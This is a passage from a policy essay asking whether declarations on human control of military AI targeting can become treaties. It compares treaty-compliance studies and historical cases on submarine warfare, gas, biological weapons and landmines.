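These limits matter less for the modest conclusion that some declarations lead to treaties and others do not. One good counterexample is enough to refute the claim that declarations naturally grow into treaties, and these cases include several. The claim that they never do is equally wrong. The cases give much weaker support to any particular method of turning a declaration into a treaty.

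### Where the human responsibility principles stand

Military demand for a weapon is the factor that best fits which declarations led to treaties, and it counts against the principles. Armies want software that finds targets faster and drones that keep working when the enemy jams the radio. The principles are worded too loosely to restrict such systems much, whereas a treaty requiring a person to examine each target would severely limit their use.

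The Cold War cases suggest seeking a treaty on a use of military AI that armies could give up more easily. Letting a computer decide to use nuclear weapons is an obvious candidate, since no government gains much from it. In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that humans should keep control of that decision. But even this treaty would not be easy to get, as the American, British and French votes against the 2025 General Assembly resolution showed. A narrow treaty can also reduce the pressure for a broader one. Kimball and Boese think this happened after 1963, when the most visible nuclear tests stopped and the public lost interest in the others.

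Compliance with a rule requiring human judgement is about as hard to check as compliance with a ban on biological weapons was. That difficulty did not prevent the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, but it might prevent a treaty that armies expected to constrain them. Limits on where and for how long a weapon may search for targets are easier to check, so they would be a better subject for a first treaty than human judgement in general.

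Support from the leading powers has declined since 2019. The Oslo process shows that a treaty is possible without them, but such a treaty would bind only the states that joined.

The lack of a deadline would be the easiest thing to change. In 2020 Human Rights Watch urged states to agree to start negotiations by the end of 2021, but they did not. The expert group's 2028 deadline is only for a report, whereas the 46 governments in Oslo promised a treaty by a set date. Far more states already want negotiations on autonomous weapons than supported Norway when it began its effort.

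A government that hosted talks on a human responsibility treaty could probably attract many delegates, but it would have less evidence to show them. Cluster munitions left unexploded bomblets that people could count and photograph, and survivors spoke at the meetings, whereas nobody can photograph an officer's lack of attention. Supporters of a treaty could still shift the burden of proof, as the cluster munitions talks did, by asking any government that wants to keep a targeting system to publish how often its officers catch the system's mistakes.

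## Whether binding treaties restrain armies better

Armies break binding law too, which is a problem for critics who call the human responsibility principles unenforceable, since they usually want a treaty and assume that armies would obey it better. Almost every state belongs to the Geneva Conventions, yet Geneva Academy's *New IHL in Focus Report* documents widespread war crimes, committed with impunity, in 23 armed conflicts between July 2024 and December 2025.

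Armies might have behaved worse without treaties, so this record does not prove that treaties are useless. Political scientists have tried to find out whether treaties restrain armies by comparing the conduct of states that had ratified the laws of war with that of states that had not.

### What the compliance studies found

In *Covenants Without the Sword* (2006), Valentino, Huth and Croco studied every war between states from 1900 to 2003. They estimated how many civilians each side killed intentionally and recorded whether it had joined the Hague or Geneva Conventions. They then used regression to estimate the effect of treaty membership while holding constant other factors, such as military strategy and the length of the war.

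Valentino and colleagues found no evidence that treaty members killed fewer civilians than non-members. This held for democratic members, for wars in which both sides had joined, and when they left out the two world wars. Strategy mattered much more. States killed more civilians when they fought wars of attrition, counterinsurgencies, long wars or wars with expansive aims. The researchers concluded that governments target civilians when they expect this to force an early surrender or damage the enemy's war production.

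The political scientist James Morrow reached a more hopeful conclusion in *When Do States Follow the Laws of War?* (2007), which found that ratification by both sides strengthens reciprocity, meaning that each side's conduct depends more on the other's. *The Laws of War as an International Institution* (Morrow 2009), the draft of a later book, describes the data. For each pair of enemies in twentieth-century wars, researchers scored how often and how seriously each side broke the rules on subjects such as prisoners, poison gas and bombing. Of the 947 cases with evidence, 41 per cent showed full compliance, 32 per cent high, 21 per cent low and 6 per cent none.

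In a simple comparison, states that had ratified the relevant treaty behaved no better than the rest. Morrow found an effect of ratification only after allowing for the subject of the rule and the enemy's behaviour. Enemies tended to treat each other alike, with scores no more than one level apart in more than 90 per cent of cases. When both had ratified, their responses to each other were between 28 and 162 per cent stronger than in other cases. Democracies that had ratified also behaved better than democracies that had not, but ratifying alone made little difference to how other governments behaved.

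The subject of the rule mattered at least as much. Compliance was best on chemical and biological weapons and worst on the treatment of civilians. Morrow argues that this is because soldiers cannot use gas unless their commanders issue it, whereas anyone with a rifle can shoot a civilian. Crimes by individual soldiers also make it hard to tell whether the enemy government is trying to comply, so one side may retaliate for something nobody ordered. Bombing, which Morrow counts as having no treaty of its own, ranked fourth of eight subjects for compliance, above the treatment of prisoners and the wounded, which detailed treaties cover.

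### How both studies can be right

Valentino and colleagues mainly asked whether treaty members behave better on average, while Morrow also asked whether they respond more strongly to their enemies' conduct. A treaty can strengthen that response without changing average behaviour. Suppose an army fights equally many wars against enemies that comply and enemies that do not. Without a treaty, it complies in 60 per cent of its wars against the compliant enemies and 40 per cent of its wars against the others. With a treaty, these figures become 80 and 20 per cent, and the average remains 50 per cent.

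| Share of enemies that comply | Army's average compliance without the treaty | With the treaty |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 45% | 35% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 75% | 55% | 65% |

In this example, the treaty improves behaviour when most enemies comply and worsens it when most do not. If half comply, a researcher comparing averages would find no effect, even though the treaty had made the army's conduct depend much more on the enemy's. The real effect seems milder. Morrow found that full compliance was somewhat more common when both sides had ratified, and the published book, *Order within anarchy*, also reports that joint ratification strengthens compliance as well as reciprocity.

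The two studies also measured different things. Valentino and colleagues counted only civilian deaths, and Morrow found that compliance was worst on the treatment of civilians. Both findings could therefore be right if treaties do little to protect civilians but more to protect soldiers from gas.

Both sets of data have weaknesses. Morrow's team counted a country that had no chemical weapons as complying with the ban, reasoning that it could have made some. This makes the chemical weapons treaties look more effective, since many of those countries may never have wanted the weapons. On some other subjects, the team assumed a standard level of compliance when historical sources had no information, though Morrow found similar patterns after dropping the cases in which either side's score was assumed.

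Neither study can fully separate the effect of ratifying from the reasons for it. Governments that already intend to spare prisoners may be the ones that ratify, the problem Downs, Rocke and Barsoom raised about compliance in general. Morrow sees this partly as a benefit of treaties, because a government that refuses to ratify warns its enemies what to expect.

The most serious limitation of these studies for AI-assisted targeting is what researchers count as a violation. Christoph Dworschak and Hyunjung Park point out in *Quantifying Compliance* (Articles of War, 2024) that data on intentional killing include some deaths that the law permits and omit many that it forbids. An army that kills civilians because it failed to take feasible precautions has broken IHL, but the main datasets try to exclude accidental deaths. If an officer approved a strike on the wrong house after 20 seconds, the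 resulting deaths would not appear in them. The studies therefore provide little evidence about whether a treaty would make officers more careful.

Newer research looks more closely at who might punish a violation. Prorok and Appel (2014) reused Valentino and colleagues' data and found that states complied more when they had reason to fear pressure from democratic allies and trading partners. However, Bussmann and Schneider (2016), as summarised in Articles of War, found that the presence of the Red Cross did little to reduce deliberate killings of civilians in 72 countries between 1989 and 2004.

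### The submarine rules and the Second World War

The London Protocol of 1936 was binding and fairly precise. It forbade submarines to sink a merchant ship before putting the crew and passengers in a place of safety, unless the ship refused to stop or resisted. Germany joined that November. Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, recount that on the day Britain declared war in 1939, Hitler ordered German submarines to follow these rules. Within weeks, Germany allowed attacks without warning on some merchant ships. The United States ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor.

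The rules had been written for surface warships. A submarine depends on stealth, and once it surfaced to give a warning, a merchant ship could ram it, shoot at it or report its position by radio. It also had no room for the crew of the ship it sank. Governments reaffirmed the rules even though they knew of these problems from the First World War, when similar rules had broken down.

Governments feared both bombing and gas, and Britain and Germany at first avoided bombing each other's cities. Scharre and Lamberth trace the collapse of that restraint to the night of 24 August 1940, when German crews lost their way and bombed central London by mistake. Britain retaliated against Berlin, and both sides escalated. Yet neither used gas against the other, even while they were destroying each other's cities.

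Scharre and Lamberth attribute the difference mainly to how clear the limits were. They draw on the economist Thomas Schelling, who argued that both sides could recognise "no gas" as a limit without discussing it, whereas "some gas" would have raised endless questions about how much and where. Bombing was already a matter of degree because both sides accepted attacks on military targets, many of which were near houses. Leaders could also control gas by keeping it in central stores, but they could not control where every bomb fell.

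In *Which Norms Matter?* (1997), the political scientist Jeffrey Legro offered another explanation, that what each military had trained for and believed in predicted restraint better than the strength of the rules did. He rated the rules on submarines, bombing and gas by how specific they were, how long they had lasted and how widely governments accepted them. The submarine rules rated highest but were among the first to fail. The German navy had prepared its submarines to attack trade, while the British navy was built around battleships and kept to the rules for longer. The Royal Air Force believed in bombing the enemy's homeland, while the German air force was designed more to support the army. The German army relied on rapid movement and had little enthusiasm for gas.

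Legro's account also fits the earlier British bombing of industry in the Ruhr, which the story of the accidental raid leaves out. That bombing began in May 1940, three months before the mistake over London. German aircraft had by then bombed Warsaw and Rotterdam, though in support of ground attacks. The accident may have hastened an escalation that the British air force had long been planning for.

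Legro's evidence comes from three kinds of weapon in one war, and a military's culture is hard to measure separately from its behaviour. Legro also means something different by a clear rule than Scharre and Lamberth do. The submarine protocol stated precisely what a captain had to do, but it did not draw a simple line between using a weapon and not using it. If Legro is right, the habits officers learn in the Pentagon's planned Autonomous Warfare Command could matter more than whether their rules come from a directive or a treaty.

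### Germs, gas and inspectors

The Soviet Union, one of the three governments that kept the official copies of the Biological Weapons Convention, broke the treaty for about 20 years. Around the time the treaty took effect, the Soviet government created Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that secretly developed weapons. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The convention has no inspectors, and a government that suspects a violation can complain only to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Western governments learned how large the programme was after one of its scientists, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989.

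The Biological Weapons Convention set a clear rule by banning the weapons altogether, but the Soviet Union kept a secret programme anyway. The United States had already destroyed its own stocks, so Soviet leaders did not have to fear that it would respond in kind. Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat official who later moved to the United States, recalled assuming that the Americans were cheating too. Inspections might have exposed the Soviet programme and corrected that belief.

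The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 created an inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). By July 2023 the OPCW had confirmed the destruction of every stockpile that members had declared, more than 72,000 tonnes. The treaty was not the only cause, because Congress had ordered the destruction of most of the American stockpile in 1985. But the inspectors let each government see that others were destroying their stockpiles.

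Syria joined the convention only under threat of attack. Its forces killed hundreds of people with sarin near Damascus in August 2013, and President Obama prepared to bomb the country in response. Russia then helped arrange for Syria to join and hand over its weapons, and about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals had left the country by the following summer. But the government had kept or remade some sarin, and it also dropped chlorine, which has many civilian uses. Investigators from the UN and the OPCW blamed the government for a sarin attack that killed more than 80 people in Khan Shaykhun in April 2017. That November, Russia vetoed an extension of the investigators' mandate.

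The OPCW's members then gave its staff the power to identify attackers, and in 2021 they suspended Syria's voting rights. Bashar al-Assad stayed in power until rebels overthrew him in December 2024. Scharre and Lamberth argue that he used gas because he did not fear retribution, and note that Germany in the Second World War used gas only against people who could not respond in kind. Inspection removed most of Syria's declared arsenal and established who had broken the rule, but it could not make other governments act on the finding.

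Price and Tannenwald argue in *Norms and Deterrence* that deterrence cannot by itself explain why states have so rarely used chemical or nuclear weapons, and that a norm against using them also played a part.

### Landmines

The 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines has led its members to destroy more than 55 million stockpiled mines. Finland, which joined in 2012, destroyed about a million that it had kept to defend its long border with Russia. The human responsibility principles have not required any government to give up a weapon it already owned.

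The United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan never joined the treaty banning anti-personnel mines, but the open trade in these mines almost stopped, and the United States hardly used them after 1991. It presumably had other reasons too, since it fought mostly abroad with overwhelming air power and did not need minefields to protect its own borders. Russia has laid mines in Ukraine on an enormous scale. In November 2024 the United States agreed to supply anti-personnel mines to Ukraine, a member of the treaty.

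Five members then left because they feared a Russian invasion. The withdrawals of Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania took effect in December 2025, Finland's in January 2026 and Poland's in February. A withdrawal normally takes effect six months after notice, but a state that is at war when the six months end cannot leave until the war is over. Ukraine announced in July 2025 that it was suspending the treaty instead, although the text has no provision for suspension.

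The withdrawals show that a binding treaty does not hold a government to a rule once that government thinks its survival may depend on the weapon. But to leave, each of the five governments had to obtain its parliament's approval, explain itself publicly and wait six months. The Finnish parliament voted 157 to 18 to leave. By comparison, President Trump ordered a rewrite of Directive 3000.09 in one paragraph of a memorandum, and a government can abandon the Guiding Principles without announcing it.

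### Which conditions need a treaty

Scharre and Lamberth compared attempts to limit weapons, from ancient bans on poison to modern treaties, and concluded that a limit's legal status has "little to no bearing" on its success. They argue that success depends first on whether governments want the limit, which depends mostly on how useful the weapon is and how horrible it seems. The limit must then be workable, meaning that it is clear, governments can comply with it in practice, and they have some way to see whether others are complying. A limit is also easier to sustain when fewer countries are involved.

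Their evidence includes limits that held without any treaty. The Australia Group, an informal arrangement begun in 1985, restricts exports that could help countries make chemical or biological weapons. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union held back from pursuing anti-satellite weapons, though no formal agreement required it. By contrast, governments broke binding rules on gas in the First World War and on bombing in the Second.

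The conclusion may be too strong, because legal form can affect the other conditions. Scharre and Lamberth themselves note that formal agreements help governments establish what is permitted. Morrow's finding about joint ratification also suggests that public legal commitments change how enemies respond to each other.

| Condition | Possible without a treaty? | What a treaty can add |
|---|---|---|
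| Low military value | Yes | Very little |
| Reciprocity | Yes, if both sides understand the limit | A public commitment that strengthens each side's response |
| A clear line | Yes, if it is as simple as "no gas" | Agreed definitions for less simple limits |
| Practical ability to comply | Yes | Nothing, and a badly written treaty may demand the impossible |
| Checking | Yes, where satellites or spies can see enough | Inspectors with a right of entry |

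Legal form matters most for verifying compliance, since few governments would admit foreign inspectors without a formal agreement on where they may go and what they may see. But a treaty does not remove the conflict between transparency and military secrecy, and it may not provide for inspections. Without them, it would do little to answer the critics' third premise.

A rule requiring human judgement over targets meets few of these conditions. Software that finds targets quickly is very useful, and reciprocity offers little protection to civilians in a place like Gaza, where armed groups have no comparable means of bombing. Requiring "appropriate" judgement is closer to "some gas" than to "no gas". Compliance also depends on the conduct of every officer who approves a target, which puts the rule near the bottom of Morrow's ranking, with the treatment of prisoners and civilians.

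Some narrower limits look more promising. A government could forbid its forces to connect targeting software directly to a weapon, and commanders could enforce this centrally by controlling which systems the army installs. A ban on autonomous weapons that target people, which the ICRC wants, would also be simpler than a rule about how much human control is enough. However, even the simplest version of the ban would have to define when a weapon is targeting a person, and an army under attack by infantry might value such a weapon highly.

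Detailed wording can also help a government evade a rule. In 1899 states banned projectiles whose purpose was to spread poison gas. Germany released gas from cylinders at Ypres in 1915 and claimed it had not broken the treaty. Scharre and Lamberth advise that early rules on new technology should focus on what a weapon is intended to do, because governments are bad at predicting technical details. In September 2026 the CCW's expert group instead defined autonomous weapons by what they can do. That definition is harder to evade by claiming an innocent purpose, but more exposed to changes in how armies connect sensors, computers and launchers.

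### What treaty advocates reply

Campaigners for a treaty argue that law also stigmatises a weapon, even among governments that never join, though they do not generally expect a treaty to stop every violation. The ban on cluster munitions provides some support for this argument. The United States had not joined it, but Textron, the last American manufacturer, announced in 2016 that it would stop making the weapons, citing falling orders and the political climate. Banks and pension funds had been refusing to invest in companies that made them. A company that sells targeting software might face similar pressure if a treaty prohibited a particular use of that software.

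But a weapon can be stigmatized even if no treaty binds the states that have it. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, although none of the nuclear powers has accepted a general legal ban on using them. The stigma against mines, however, did not stop Russia from using them in Ukraine.

The stronger argument for treaties concerns procurement. A weapon takes years to develop, and an army whose government has ratified a ban cannot lawfully plan its defence around the banned weapon. When a war begins, it may have neither the weapon nor soldiers trained to use it. Finland was able to leave the mine treaty in 2026, but by then it had destroyed a million mines. Software is easier to replace than mines. Unless a government had also gone without the drones, tests and training that autonomous weapons need, a treaty banning them would not delay it if it changed its mind.

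Binding law also gives courts rules to apply. In the 1980s, Frans van Anraat, a Dutch businessman, sold Iraq chemicals that it used to make mustard gas. A Dutch court convicted him in 2005 of complicity in war crimes. The judges could rely on a binding prohibition on chemical warfare, which Iraq had accepted long before, whereas a voluntary declaration could not have supported the same conviction.

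A court is less useful when every side has broken the rule. The Nuremberg tribunal found that Karl Dönitz, who had commanded Germany's submarines, had violated the 1936 protocol. It did not base his sentence on those violations, because Britain and the United States had also sunk ships without warning. A treaty on human judgement could fail in the same way if it required a long examination of every target and its members abandoned that requirement in their first serious war. They would have a better chance of obeying a narrower rule, and enforcing it in court, if officers could follow it under fire. For example, the treaty could require a second person to check any target software proposes.
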